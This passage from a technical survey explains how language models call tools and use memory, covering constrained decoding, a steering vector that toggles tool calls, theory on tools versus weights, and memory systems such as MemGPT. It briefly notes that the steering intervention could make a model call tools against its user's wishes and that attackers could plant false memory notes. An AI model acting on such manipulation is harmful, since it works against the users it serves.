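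The request for gas mark 6 goes wrong every time. The schema can't express gas marks, so the software blocks the model's clear first choice and scales up the probabilities of two tokens that together had 10%. The oven receives a valid instruction to heat to six degrees. Without the constraint, the tool would probably have returned an error, and the model could have converted gas mark 6 to 200 degrees Celsius and tried again.

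Schick and colleagues used the simplest form of this operation to test Toolformer without its tools. They set the probability of one token, the marker that opens a call, to zero.

### Choosing tools in plain words

A strict format might also make it harder for a model to choose the right tool. *Natural Language Tools* (Johnson, Pain and West, 2025) tests an alternative without JSON. The model writes brief reasoning, then lists every available tool by name and marks each "yes" or "no". A parser runs the tools marked "yes", and a separate model call can then write the reply.

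They compared this with the built-in function calling of ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. They wrote 16 messages to a music venue's customer service and 16 to a mental health assistant. Each model received each message five times with the original prompts and five times with reworded ones, under both methods, for 6,400 trials in all. A trial counted as correct only if the model chose exactly the right set of tools.

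Accuracy rose from 69.1% with structured calls to 87.5% with plain words. Models with open weights gained 26.1 percentage points on average, and closed models gained 10.6. GPT-5 rose from 85.9% to 92.2%, and Kimi K2 from about 40% to 90%. The plain-word method also used 31% fewer tokens. The average gain was 15.4 points with the reworded prompts and 21.2 with the originals.

The experiment doesn't show that JSON caused the difference. The plain-word prompt also had the model think first, choose tools in a separate step, and go through the whole list. Any of these could help with structured calls too. The scoring may also have contributed to the difference. Of the 32 messages, 14 required several tools at once, and the structured method failed more often on these. A model that called one tool and waited for the result before calling the next would fail the trial, even if it would have finished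 the job in normal use.

None of the tools took arguments, either. A "yes" beside `update_event` doesn't specify which meeting to move or when, so a full version of the method would need some format for those values. Johnson and colleagues suggest that closed models gained less because their developers had trained them more on structured calls. If so, newer models with more of this training may gain even less.

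### The signal that starts a call

A model has to begin a call before it can get the format right or wrong. In Qwen3, a call opens with a special marker, which is the first token the model writes if it doesn't reason first. Gong, Han and colleagues used this fact in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (October 2026) to look for the signal inside the model that starts a call.

Researchers built 500 pairs of programming requests that differed in a single verb. Qwen3-8B called a tool when asked to "write" a function and answered in text when asked to "discuss" it. As the model reads a prompt, each layer computes a list of numbers for every token. The researchers took the layer 24 numbers for the last token of each prompt and averaged the difference between the two kinds of request over 300 pairs. They call the result the tool-call vector.

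On the 200 remaining pairs, adding this vector to "discuss" requests raised the share of calls from 0% to 100%, and subtracting it from "write" requests lowered the share from 100% to 0%. With its strength adjusted, the vector also switched calls on and off in every test with web searches, database queries and emails. It had less effect in long customer service conversations with many tools, where subtracting it stopped 36.7% of calls and adding it turned 70.0% of text replies into calls. A random vector of the same size changed at most 1.5%.

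The signal seems mainly to suppress calls. With a full prompt, the model began a call with a probability of 85% when the request was neutral, but 0.4% when it was to discuss or analyse something. When Gong and colleagues removed the instructions on how to format a call, the probability fell to almost zero for both types of request. When they kept only those instructions and removed the tool definitions and the description of the model's role, it rose above 99% for both. So the format instructions made the model ready to call, and the wording of the request could stop it from doing so. When they switched off five of the internal features that opposed a call, out of more than 650,000, the model began a call on 25.5% of requests to discuss or analyse something.

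Gong and colleagues found a similar vector in six other models, though it worked less well in IBM's Granite. How readily a model calls tools depends on the setting. Cheng and colleagues tested Qwen3 reasoning models on mathematics with Python available, and the models hardly ever used it. Gong and colleagues' main experiments used only request pairs in which the verb had changed the model's behaviour, and they did not examine whether the calls named a suitable tool or had correct arguments. They warn that someone could use the same intervention to make a model call tools against its user's wishes.

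## Why give a model a tool instead of training the ability into it?

A developer who wants a model to multiply large numbers can train it on multiplication, or train it to call tools and give it a calculator. The second option also takes training, but the developer can reuse that training for every later tool. The same choice arises with facts, such as a company's prices, which a model could memorise or look up. Researchers have tried to prove that tools give a model abilities it can't get from text alone, but they have also found tasks on which models perform worse with a tool.

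### The argument for a general interface

The case for offering very different capacities in one form rests on three premises:

1. A language model's output is text.
2. If a capacity's request and reply can take the form of text, a developer can offer it as a function.
3. A model that reads a function's description can use the function without having trained on it.

If all three hold, a new capacity costs its developer some code and a paragraph of description, and the model stays as it is.

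Language models write text, so a tool receives what a model has worked out internally only if the model writes it down. Suppose a model has followed a long, sarcastic conversation and calls a translation tool for one sentence. The tool gets the sentence with no indication that it is sarcastic, unless the schema has a field for tone and the model fills it in.

The premise about requests and replies covers many tasks, since text can encode a database query or the position of a robot arm, but it doesn't account for delay. If each round trip takes half a second, a model can correct the arm's grip only twice a second, which is too slow for a slipping glass. The usual remedy is to put the fast control loop inside the function. A `grasp_glass` tool could run its own controller, and the model would only choose when to use it. That works, but someone then has to build the skill into the tool. Delays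 also add up in office work, where ten calls that each depend on the previous one would take five seconds at half a second per call.

The weakest premise is that a model can use a tool from its description. *ToLeaP* (2025), an evaluation of tool learning, finds that models fail to apply their experience with tools to new ones. It attributes this to shortcut learning, in which a model picks up surface patterns that happen to work in training. *Chain-of-Tools* (2025) counts cases where a model calls a tool it knows from training when it should have called an unfamiliar one. In *Improving Tool Internalization for Small Models*, a student project at Stanford, Bohacek and Zhang report that a few examples in the prompt are often not enough to teach a small model a new tool. But most of Anthropic's tool traffic goes to functions that developers define themselves, so models evidently can use tools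 from a description. Many of those functions probably resemble ones in the training data, so the premise is more likely to hold for a calendar than for an instrument that a laboratory built itself.

Descriptions also leave things out. The definition of `update_event` in the meeting example gives the start time as "e.g. 2026-10-08T15:00", with no time zone. If the calendar service reads that as UTC, a user in Paris gets a meeting at 17:00 instead of 15:00. *Pushing the Limits of LLM Tool Calling* (Hao, Jin and colleagues) finds that models often fail at tasks with several steps because they don't know enough about the tools. Concrete knowledge from individual cases reliably helped the models, while abstract knowledge about intentions helped little. A developer can therefore improve a definition with worked examples, but the harness sends those examples with every request. With a large collection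 of tools, this adds a lot of text to each request. *TInR* (2026) instead trains knowledge of the tools into the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

Another objection is that a model needs knowledge to realise that it should look something up. Suppose a user mentions that they take lithium and asks for a good painkiller. Ibuprofen can raise lithium to dangerous levels, but a model that has never learned of any connection between the two has no reason to check. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) partly answers this objection. It found that a model's internal states reliably indicate whether a task needs a tool, even when the model fails to call one. A simple linear probe could read this signal, and using the probe's output to choose how the model's response begins gave a better balance of accuracy and cost than prompting alone. This helps when a model has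 the relevant knowledge but doesn't act on it, so it wouldn't help with the painkiller if the model had never learned of a link between the two drugs.

### A proof that tools extend what a model can do

Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, set out to prove that a tool expands a model's abilities. They start from an earlier theorem about reinforcement learning on text alone. Such training changes how likely each output is, but it never finds a correct solution that had a probability of exactly zero in the original model.

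Let *y* be a trajectory, meaning the whole text of one attempt, including any tool results, and let *p*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that a model produces it in response to the prompt *x*. The model's support is everything it can produce at all:

supp(*p*) = { *y* : *p*(*y* | *x*) > 0 }

An ordinary language model gives every possible next token at least a tiny probability, so by this definition it can already write any text whatsoever, including a correct proof of any provable theorem. Lin and Xu therefore also use the empirical support, which leaves out everything less likely than a threshold *ε*:

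supp<sub>*ε*</sub>(*p*) = { *y* : *p*(*y* | *x*) ≥ *ε* }

They prove that, for some *ε* and some family of problems, the empirical support of a text-only model is a strict subset of the empirical support of the same model with a tool.

To show that the tool adds something, they use a random oracle, a device from cryptography. It is an imaginary box that returns *m* random bits for each new input and repeats its earlier answer if the input comes up again. Take a problem whose solution includes the box's output for *x*. A model with the box as a tool can ask for the output. A model without it has to guess, and each guess succeeds with probability 2<sup>−*m*</sup>. If *y*\* is a complete correct solution, then

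*q*<sub>text</sub>(*y*\* | *x*) = *p*<sub>tool</sub>(*y*\* | *x*) · 2<sup>−*m*</sup>

For *m* = 128, there are about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible outputs. If the model with the tool writes the solution half the time, the model without it does so with a probability of about 1.5 × 10<sup>−39</sup>. Even a billion guesses a second for the age of the universe would have only about a one-in-a-trillion chance of producing the right bits. With *ε* = 0.01, the solution is therefore in the empirical support of the model with the tool, but far outside that of the model without it.

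The meeting example has the same structure if the calendar gives each event a random 128-bit ID. A model can't work out the ID of tomorrow's meeting by reasoning, but it can look it up with one call to `read_calendar`. The argument is therefore strongest for information the model doesn't have, and weaker for computation. A real hash function such as SHA-256 may look like a random oracle, but it follows a published procedure that a text-only model could in principle carry out.

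The proof also has a gap. Lin and Xu argue that the tool takes nothing away because a model can choose never to call it, and so can still write everything the text-only model can. This is enough for probabilities above zero, but their theorem is about probabilities above *ε*. Suppose the text-only model writes a correct solution with a probability of 0.02, and *ε* is again 0.01. Given a tool, the model calls it in 60% of attempts and otherwise behaves as before. The old solution now has a probability of 0.008, which is below *ε*, so it is no longer in the empirical support. A model that never called the tool would keep this solution, but it would lose the benefit of the oracle on the same prompt.

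The proof for the random oracle works if we count only correct solutions. The text-only model has no correct solution above the threshold in that case, so adding a tool can't remove any. The proof then shows that tools strictly help on some problems, which is a weaker claim than that a tool never makes a model worse.

In an appendix, Lin and Xu extend the argument informally to web search, outside memory, programs that check answers, and games. The harder a search result is to predict, the less likely a model is to write it by chance. They add that a tool need not return the same output every time. This is correct for support, but support includes everything a model can write, true or false, so a tool that returned random numbers would enlarge it just as well. A larger support leads to more correct answers only if the tool's output is correct or the model detects when it is wrong.

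### Ten million cases on a token budget

For computation, Lin and Xu make a different argument, based on length. Suppose a problem requires a check of ten million cases. A model with a Python interpreter can write:

```python
for i in range(10_000_000):
    check(i)
```

With the definition of `check`, this might take a few dozen tokens. A model without an interpreter has to write out every case, which takes 100 million tokens at ten tokens per case. In Lin and Xu's experiments, a response could have at most 16,384 tokens, enough for about 1,600 cases.

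They call a strategy feasible under a budget *B* if the model can carry it out in at least one way that uses at most *B* tokens, counting the prompt and all text to and from the tool. In their second theorem, they claim that for any non-trivial class of algorithms there is a problem size *n<sub>B</sub>* such that, for any budget *B*, the model with the tool has strictly more feasible strategies. The proof supports a weaker claim, that for each budget there is a problem size too large for it. The theorem as worded can't be right, because it requires one problem size to be too large for every budget, and 100 million tokens is enough for the ten million cases. The weaker claim is enough in practice because every real budget is finite.

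The theorem compares ways of carrying out the same algorithm, so it doesn't rule out a shortcut. A model asked how many numbers up to ten million are multiples of seven could check them all, or could divide once and get 1,428,571. The claim that a program takes a constant number of tokens also depends on where the data is. In Lin and Xu's example, a numerical library solves a system of 1,000 equations with 1,000 unknowns in one line. The matrix has a million entries, which take up at least a million tokens if they are in the prompt, with or without the tool. The program avoids using those tokens only if it can read the entries from a file.

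Tools matter even more for a model with a small fixed memory. State space models, an alternative to the transformer design behind most language models, compress the preceding text into a memory of constant size, which makes them efficient on long texts. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi et al., 2025) proves that such a model can't accurately solve "truly long-form" generation problems, as the paper defines them, on its own. With interactive access to the right tools and suitable training data for each problem, it can learn to solve any tractable problem, including instances longer than those in training. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (Zubić, Li et al., 2026) treats the same family of models as machines with a fixed number of bits. A machine with *k* bits has at most 2<sup>*k*</sup> internal states, so it can't keep an exact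 count beyond that many values without outside storage.

### Tests on competition mathematics

To test their theory, Lin and Xu trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on 10,000 mathematics problems, with a Python interpreter available, and compared it with Qwen3-8B working only in text. They measured pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of *k* attempts. If a tool only made the model more consistent, the text-only model should catch up as *k* grows.

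| Attempts per problem | AIME 2024: tool / text (%) | AIME 2025: tool / text (%) | Omni-MATH-512: tool / text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.3 / 63.3 | 68.4 / 51.8 | 51.3 / 35.9 |
| 16 | 90.2 / 83.1 | 91.2 / 76.1 | 72.3 / 55.7 |
| 256 | 96.7 / 90.0 | 96.7 / 86.7 | 82.0 / 68.4 |

Without the tool, the model didn't catch up, even with 256 attempts. Each year of AIME has only 30 problems, so the final gaps there amount to two problems in one year and three in the other. Omni-MATH-512, a set of 512 very hard problems, is better evidence. The model solved 15.4% of these problems only with the tool and 1.8% only in text. The 1.8% is consistent with the gap in the proof, but because the attempts are random, a handful of problems may fall into either group by luck.

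The comparison isn't quite even. Lin and Xu label the text-only model as plain Qwen3-8B, so it apparently lacked the tool model's extra training, which may explain some of the difference on a single attempt. This matters less at 256 attempts. In earlier work they cite, reinforcement learning on text improved a model's results on the first attempt, but the original model solved more problems when both had many attempts. Plain Qwen3-8B may therefore be a stronger baseline at 256 attempts than a version trained further on text.

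The tool was useful for more than arithmetic. Lin and Xu had Gemini 2.5 Pro rate how readily a standard algorithm could solve each problem. Even on the problems least suited to computation, the model with Python led the model without it by about nine percentage points at 256 attempts. One problem was to count the pairs of numbers up to 100 for which a certain polygon exists. The model derived an equation by reasoning in text, then wrote a program to test all 10,000 pairs, which returned 940. But when the researchers trained the model to use Python earlier in its reasoning, the average number of rounds of code on AIME 2025 rose from 1.3 to 3.3 with no significant change in accuracy.

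### How much can a model memorise?

A model that answers from its weights has to store the answers there, and several researchers have calculated how much room that takes. Houliston, Odonnat and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Benefits of In-Tool Learning for Large Language Models*, consider facts that consist of a name, an attribute and a value, such as a person, "birthplace" and "Germany". If a model has *P* parameters of *b* bits each, it needs at least

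*P* ≥ (|*N*| / *b*) · Σ<sub>*a*</sub> log<sub>2</sub> |*V<sub>a</sub>*|

parameters to memorise any possible database, where |*N*| is the number of names and |*V<sub>a</sub>*| is the number of values that attribute *a* can take. The proof is a counting argument. The parameters have at most 2<sup>*bP*</sup> different settings, and each possible database needs a setting of its own.

In experiments by Houliston and colleagues, each person has a birthplace (7 options), a birth date (16,800), an address (213) and an occupation (100). That comes to about 31 bits per person. Earlier research suggests that language models store around 2 bits per parameter in practice, so each person takes up about 16 parameters, or 4 per fact. At that rate, a model would need some 125 billion parameters to store these four facts about the world's eight billion people. The tiny models that Houliston and colleagues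 trained from scratch used roughly 8 parameters per fact, twice this estimate.

Houliston and colleagues prove that, with a database tool, there is a transformer with at most eight layers whose size depends only on the number of attributes, not on the number of people. It has to recognise which attribute the user wants, copy the name into a query, and copy the returned value into the answer. Karpas and colleagues relied on the same kind of copying for their calculator. The theorem doesn't show that training will find such a model, and it assumes that the database is correct. Copying can also go wrong. An illustration in the paper shows the database returning a birth year of 1998 and the model answering 1988, though this is presumably a typing error.

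With fewer than about 1,000 facts in the training data, the tiny models memorised the answers even though they had a database, and failed when the researchers swapped in a new one. With more facts, they learned the general rule for writing a query, and from then on extra facts needed almost no extra parameters.

Houliston and colleagues then fine-tuned existing models with 135 million to 8 billion parameters on up to 50,000 new facts. Models that memorised the facts got worse at HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible end to a passage, and the smaller models declined most. Models that learned to query a database kept nearly all of their ability, and needed fewer than 20 training steps once there were enough facts to make the tool worthwhile. The researchers attribute the decline to both limited capacity and interference between new and old knowledge. By their formula, 50,000 facts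 need only about 200,000 parameters, less than 0.2% of the smallest model, so interference looks like the main cause unless earlier training had already filled that model. If so, a better way of adding facts could reduce the damage, whereas no method could overcome a hard limit on capacity.

In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) consider a model that has to verify whether *a* + *b* = *c*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers below *M*. There are about 2*M*<sup>3</sup> combinations of *a*, *b* and *c*, or two billion when *a* and *b* have up to three digits. They argue that without a tool, the model's weights must therefore retain an amount of information about the training examples that grows at least in proportion to *M*<sup>3</sup>. With a tool that checks the sum, the amount is zero.

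This bound treats addition as a table, with every sum a separate fact. People add by a short rule about carrying digits, and a model that had learned the rule wouldn't need the table. The bound suits birthdays better, since no rule predicts them. The zero assumes that the model and the tool together always reach the right verdict, which leaves out whatever the model must learn to make the call. Kang and colleagues' practical results don't depend on the bound. They had a small model generate several solutions to a problem and write code to check each one. The system discarded solutions that failed, and a scoring model chose among the rest. With this method, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters outperformed one with 8 billion on MATH, a set of competition problems.

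### The case for weights

Houliston and colleagues acknowledge that knowledge in the weights is quicker to use, because a model that has memorised a fact can answer without writing a query or waiting for a reply. They also found that a model needed fewer parameters to memorise facts that were related, as when relatives in their data shared a birthplace and an address. Much of what people want from a model, such as grammar or common sense, has far more structure than a list of random birth dates.

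A tool can also make a model worse at something it already does well. In *Are Tools All We Need?*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested three models on school-level word problems from GSM8K, some with irrelevant but plausible text added. They introduced function calling one part at a time to separate the effects of the format from those of the tool.

| Setup | Qwen3-4B (%) | Qwen3-32B (%) | GPT-4.1-mini (%) |
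|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning in text | 85.4 | 91.4 | 90.7 |
| Function-calling prompt, no tool | 84.8 | 78.6 | 86.8 |
| Calls to a dummy tool | 30.6 | 50.9 | 48.8 |
| Calls to a working calculator | 52.1 | 75.8 | 76.6 |
| Calls that return the correct final answer | 89.2 | 93.4 | 82.2 |

All three models did better without the calculator. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the loss to the calling protocol, which they measure by the drop between the second and third rows. That drop probably overstates the protocol's effect, because a dummy tool also gives the model useless results. From the second row to the fourth, the loss is 33 points for the smallest model, 3 for Qwen3-32B and 10 for GPT-4.1-mini. In the last row, GPT-4.1-mini even scored lower with a tool that returned the correct final answer than it did with no tool.

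The gap was slightly wider on the original problems, although Zhang and colleagues present it as a weakness in handling distracting text. The models seem to have struggled because they were given a calculator for problems they could already solve in text. On HotpotQA, where the tools searched and read the supplied text, the models lost only 0.6 to 2.5 points. These are also small or older models, and training can reverse the effect, as it did for Qwen3 in Cheng and colleagues' experiments with Python.

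A model with tools still needs continued training. *Towards Practical Tool Usage for Continually Learning LLMs* (2024) trained models on a series of tasks. Those with tools learned arithmetic far better than those without, as long as training also repeated earlier examples. Without this repetition, the models with tools forgot more. *Factored Agents* (2025) argues that a model that memorises its tools becomes worse at learning from its context, and that developers should split these jobs between two models. However, the paper's smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, didn't become worse.

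The strongest argument against storing facts in the weights is maintenance. When a price changes, a developer can edit one row of a database, but nobody can pick out the parameters that contain the old price. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, note that facts spread over billions of parameters are hard to inspect, verify or update. To keep many facts out of the weights, they included facts retrieved from a database in the pre-training text but excluded them from the loss, much as ReTool masked the interpreter's output. They report that the resulting models perform competitively with considerably larger ones on standard tests. The weights still hold the language and general knowledge the model needs to write a sensible query.

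### The case for a long context

A developer can also put the relevant documents into the context, with no tool and no retraining. The model then doesn't have to choose search terms. Suppose a user asks whether a 40-page lease allows a dog. A search for "dog" or "pets" finds the clause that permits pets, but may miss a sentence on another page that bans all animals above the ground floor. If the whole lease is in the context, the model at least has both passages.

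This works only while the documents fit in the context window. *The Library Theorem* (Mainen, 2026) treats the window as a page of fixed size and compares two ways of finding something in a collection of *N* pages. Scanning the pages in order takes a number of reads proportional to *N*, while using an index takes about log<sub>*b*</sub> *N* reads, where *b* is the number of entries on each index page. With a million pages and 100 entries per index page, the index takes 3 reads and scanning can take a million. The advantage grows over a long task. If an agent adds to its notes and consults them at each of *T* steps, the total number of reads grows with *T*<sup>2</sup> when it scans and with *T* log<sub>*b*</sub> *T* when it uses an index.

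The comparison is between an index and a scan, so it isn't a reason to keep a lease out of the context window if it fits. Even with an index, the page the agent finds has to go into the context before the model can use it. A lookup tool saves space by adding only the selected text, and it is worth using when the collection is large and the model can tell which part it needs. For the lease, the developer might reasonably accept the cost of sending all 40 pages with every request.

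## How does memory work as a tool?

A model can write the notes that a lookup tool later searches. Suppose a harness offers two tools, `save_note` and `read_notes`. On Monday a user mentions that Anya never takes calls on Fridays, and the model calls `save_note` with that fact. The harness writes it to disk, leaving the model itself unchanged. On Thursday the user starts a new conversation and asks when to call Anya. Monday's conversation isn't in the context, but the definition of `read_notes` is, so the model can call it, and the harness adds the saved note to the context.

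For memory to work as a tool, the model has to choose to save a fact that may never matter again, and later choose to look for a note without any sign that the note exists.

### MemGPT

Packer, Wooders and colleagues (2023), in *MemGPT*, gave a model functions for managing its own memory. The version of GPT-4 they used had a context window of 8,192 tokens, which they estimated could hold about 140 short messages. Operating systems let computers run programs that need more main memory than they have by moving data to and from the disk as needed. MemGPT borrows this method, treating the context window as main memory and outside databases as the disk. The model moves text between them with function calls.

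The context has three parts:

- System instructions describe the kinds of memory and the functions. The model can't change them.
- The working context is a block of fixed size for key facts, such as the user's preferences. The model can change it, but only through function calls.
- A queue holds recent messages, calls and results. It starts with a summary of older messages.

Two databases store information outside the context. The harness automatically saves every message to the first, recall storage. The second, archival storage, holds longer texts and anything else the model saves there.

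When the prompt fills, say, 70% of the window, the harness inserts a warning so the model can save important facts from the queue. At 100%, the harness removes a batch of messages and combines them with the old summary into a new one. A fact the model didn't save may still survive in the summary, and the original message stays in recall storage, where the model can search for it.

Packer and colleagues tested MemGPT by asking models about details from five earlier chat sessions. The models without MemGPT saw only a summary of those sessions.

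| Model | Summary only (%) | With MemGPT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 38.7 | 66.9 |
| GPT-4 | 32.1 | 92.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 35.3 | 93.4 |

The gap is large, but the test conditions favoured MemGPT. Each session had about a dozen messages, so at the paper's estimate of 50 tokens per message, all five sessions come to about 3,000 tokens. That would have fitted in any of the three models' context windows, but the researchers didn't report a test with the full text. MemGPT was also instructed to give its best guess, while the other models could reply "NO ANSWER". The result is good evidence that a searchable record works better than a summary, but it provides little evidence about whether it works better than a long context.

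In another test, researchers gave GPT-4 140 pairs of random IDs, in which the value for one key could itself be another key, and asked it to follow the chain to the end. GPT-4 alone could see all the data but scored zero once a chain had three extra links. With MemGPT, it looked up one key at a time, and longer chains made no difference. The memory tool helps less when the model stops searching too soon. With MemGPT, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 began to fail at two extra links for this reason, and in a test with Wikipedia articles, MemGPT often stopped before it had gone through all the search results.

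### A current memory tool

Anthropic's *Memory tool* describes a tool that stores notes as files in a directory named `/memories`. The tool has six commands. `view` lists the directory or shows a file, `create` makes a new file, `str_replace` replaces one piece of text with another, `insert` adds text at a given line, `delete` removes a file, and `rename` changes a file's name.

Because the developer's application runs these commands, the directory doesn't have to be a real folder. A developer can map `/memories` to a separate folder for each user or to a database, and can therefore control who shares a memory and how long it lasts. The developer is also responsible for keeping the memory system safe, and Anthropic advises rejecting any path that leads outside `/memories`, limiting file sizes, and deleting files that nobody has opened for a long time. According to the documentation, Claude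 usually refuses to save sensitive information, but a developer who needs a stronger guarantee has to filter the text before storing it.

When a developer turns on the memory tool, Anthropic adds a system prompt instruction telling Claude to view its memory directory before doing anything else, record its progress as it works, and assume that its context may disappear at any moment. Claude therefore checks for notes without needing a reason to suspect that any exist. This adds at least one extra call per task, even when the notes are irrelevant.

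Two methods can shrink the context during a long task. Anthropic's *Context editing* describes one that replaces the oldest tool results with a short placeholder. By default it keeps the calls themselves, so the model can repeat a call if it needs the result again. If the memory tool is on, Claude gets a warning before results are cleared and can copy important details into a file. The other method, compaction, replaces the whole conversation with a summary. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) gives default thresholds of 100,000 tokens for clearing results and 150,000 for compaction.

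He, who works at Anthropic, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 compare eight reviews of organisms used in research on ageing, each about 41,000 tokens long. Without trimming, the context grew to 335,279 tokens, 96% of which was the text of the reviews. With compaction, a summary of about 2,783 tokens replaced everything up to that point, including four reviews that Claude had only just opened. A summary that short can include the typical lifespan of a worm, but not most of the figures in the reviews' tables. He therefore warns that compaction may lose specific numbers and exact wording. Compaction does not affect notes that the model has already saved to a file outside the context.

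Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reports an internal test on multi-step search tasks. Clearing old results improved performance by 29%, and clearing them and adding the memory tool improved it by 39%. If both figures are relative to the same baseline score, adding the memory tool raised the score about 8% above clearing alone. Anthropic doesn't give the underlying scores or a result for the memory tool alone.

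### When Anya changes her hours

Saving a new fact is easier than replacing an old one. Suppose the user in the meeting example says that Anya now works only from 8:00 to 12:00. From earlier conversations, the model has a file about her:

```
Email: anya@example.com
Hours: Mon-Fri 9:00-17:00
Best time for meetings: after 14:00
```

The model views the file and then writes:

```json
{"command": "str_replace",
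 "path": "/memories/anya.txt",
 "old_str": "Hours: Mon-Fri 9:00-17:00",
 "new_str": "Hours: Mon-Fri 8:00-12:00 (changed 7 October 2026)"}
```

The replacement should go through only if the old text occurs exactly once. If the model misquotes it, perhaps as "9-17", Anthropic recommends returning an error that the text did not appear verbatim. If the text occurs twice, the error lists the lines where it appears. Either way, the model can check the file and try again.

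The third line's advice on meetings is now useless because Anya has gone home by 14:00. The command changed only the specified text, and no error appears for the outdated line. The model has to detect that the advice depended on Anya's working hours, and that tomorrow's budget review, which it moved to 15:00, is now outside them.

Other memory designs fail at different points. A key-value store keeps each fact under a name, such as `anya_hours`. Vector search converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. It then returns the entries closest to a query. A running summary is a short text that the harness or the model rewrites as the conversation grows.

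| Design | How the new hours get in | How the old hours can survive |
|---|---|---|
| Plain files | The model edits a line | In a line or file that the model didn't check |
| Key-value store | The model writes a new value under the same key | Under a second key, such as `anya_schedule` |
| Vector search | The model or the harness adds an entry | In an old entry that matches the question equally well |
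| Running summary | The next rewrite includes the change | In a rewrite that misses the change |

Vector search has an advantage when the wording varies. The question "When can I ring Anya?" shares only her name with a note about her working hours, but their meanings are close. If her hours change, the old and new notes are about equally close to the question, so a search may return both, or only the old one. A date on each entry helps if the model or the harness uses it. A key-value store overwrites the old value, but only if the model uses the same key each time. Plain files are easy for a person to read and correct. A running summary is always in the context, so the model can read it without a tool call, but details lost in one rewrite are missing from all later ones.

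Systems often combine these designs. MemGPT has a running summary, a small block of editable text, and a vector search over its archive.

### Can models organise their own notes?

Shutova, Olenina and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents*, tested problems that a person would solve by keeping well-organised notes. Their benchmark, StructMemEval, has 73 conversations and 544 questions, with three main types of problem:

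- In tree problems, the agent reads up to 250 statements about family relationships and has to find how two people are connected. The shortest connection has ten links.
- State-tracking problems involve changes such as a move to a new city, after which the user has different neighbours.
- In counting problems, several people pay for one another, and the agent has to work out who owes what at the end.

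The researchers compared simple retrieval with two systems in which the model writes its own notes. Simple retrieval searches the stored messages by vector and gives the best matches to the model. Mem-agent keeps the model's notes in text files, while Mem0 has the model decide which memories to store and what to search for. The researchers ran both note-writing systems with and without a hint, a short description of how a person would organise notes for the task.

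| System | Trees (%) | State tracking (%) | Counting (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 18.3 | 21.4 | 40.0 |
| Mem-agent, no hint | 50.6 | 64.3 | 53.3 |
| Mem-agent, with hint | 79.4 | 78.6 | 60.0 |
| Mem0, no hint | 48.1 | 61.9 | 6.7 |
| Mem0, with hint | 74.1 | 81.0 | 64.3 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did the first two types of problem and Gemini 3 Pro the third, because the older model invented too many transactions.

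State tracking is the closest to the case of Anya's hours. In one conversation, the user moves away, meets new neighbours, and then returns home. For a question about the user's neighbours, simple retrieval tends to find messages from the middle period, which mention neighbours but are out of date. Returning 20 messages instead of 5 raised the state-tracking score only from 21% to 26%. It helped much more in counting, where retrieval with 20 messages averaged about 58%, better than Mem-agent without a hint. But it got nothing right with 50 transactions, since no selection of 20 messages can contain them all.

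The hints helped both systems on every type of problem. Shutova and colleagues conclude the models could keep a family tree or a ledger when told to, but often didn't recognise that they needed one. They suspect the models had never been trained to use their knowledge of data structures this way, and that more training might fix the problem. For now, a developer who builds an agent for one job can write the hint into the prompt. That is harder for a general assistant, because its developer doesn't know whether a user will want to track debts or neighbours.

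Some errors remained even with hints. On the accounting problems, the agents most often left transactions out, but they also entered some twice and made others up. One ledger had a 57-euro lunch in both its first and last rows, and 15 euros for a sandwich that nobody in the conversation had mentioned. An invented sandwich in an ordinary answer is gone when the conversation ends. In a memory file, it affects every later calculation. (The same is true of a false note that an attacker manages to plant, which is a subject for a later section.)

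The numbers are rough because there were only 42 state-tracking conversations, and the hint helped Mem-agent answer six more correctly. The researchers also chose problems that are nearly impossible without organised notes. They warn readers not to rank the systems, because they ran them with default settings.

### Files against dedicated memory systems

On questions about single facts, simpler tools do much better. Letta's *Benchmarking AI Agent Memory* (2025) reports a test on LoCoMo, a set of questions about long conversations between fictional people. Letta gave GPT-4o mini tools to search files containing the conversations, and this agent answered 74.0% of the questions correctly. The company Mem0 had reported 68.5% for the best version of its memory system, a version that stores facts as a graph of connected people and things.

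Letta has an interest in the outcome because its research team created MemGPT and it sells a platform for agents with memory. It was also in a dispute with Mem0, which had published scores for MemGPT that Letta could not explain. Letta took Mem0's score from Mem0's report and did not rerun the system.

Letta's software had also indexed these files for vector search, so the agent could search by meaning as well as for exact text. Letta required the agent to begin with a search and let it keep searching until it was ready to answer. For example, it could shorten a question about how Calvin stays motivated after setbacks to "Calvin motivation setbacks", and try other words if that failed. The test is therefore better evidence for letting an agent search repeatedly in its own words than for storing memory in plain files.

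Letta had stored every conversation in full, so the agent never chose what to remember. LoCoMo therefore tests how well a memory tool retrieves information, but not how well it decides what to store. Shutova and colleagues cite other research in which simple retrieval beat more complex memory systems on LoCoMo and a similar test, and they designed StructMemEval partly for this reason. The two sets of results are compatible, because a good search is enough when one old message contains the answer, but reporting a current total or a changed situation requires the agent to have kept track of updates.

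Letta attributes its result to models' training in programming, which it says makes them good at working with files. This is plausible, and Anthropic makes a similar claim about the tools it trains Claude to use, but the test had no comparison that could confirm Letta's explanation.

### Who should choose what to remember?

With automatic retrieval, the harness saves every message and adds the best matches to each new request, so no save or search is missed. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) identifies the model's choice of what to move in and out of the context as the main weakness of systems like MemGPT. If the model archives too much, the result is what the survey calls "memory blindness", in which the model has no sign that a crucial fact is in storage.

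Automatic retrieval can also miss relevant notes, because it searches for text that resembles the latest message. If a user asks for a lunch booking near the office, it may not retrieve the note about their nut allergy. A model with a memory tool could search for allergies itself. It can also correct a note, whereas a harness that only adds messages leaves contradictions to be resolved later.

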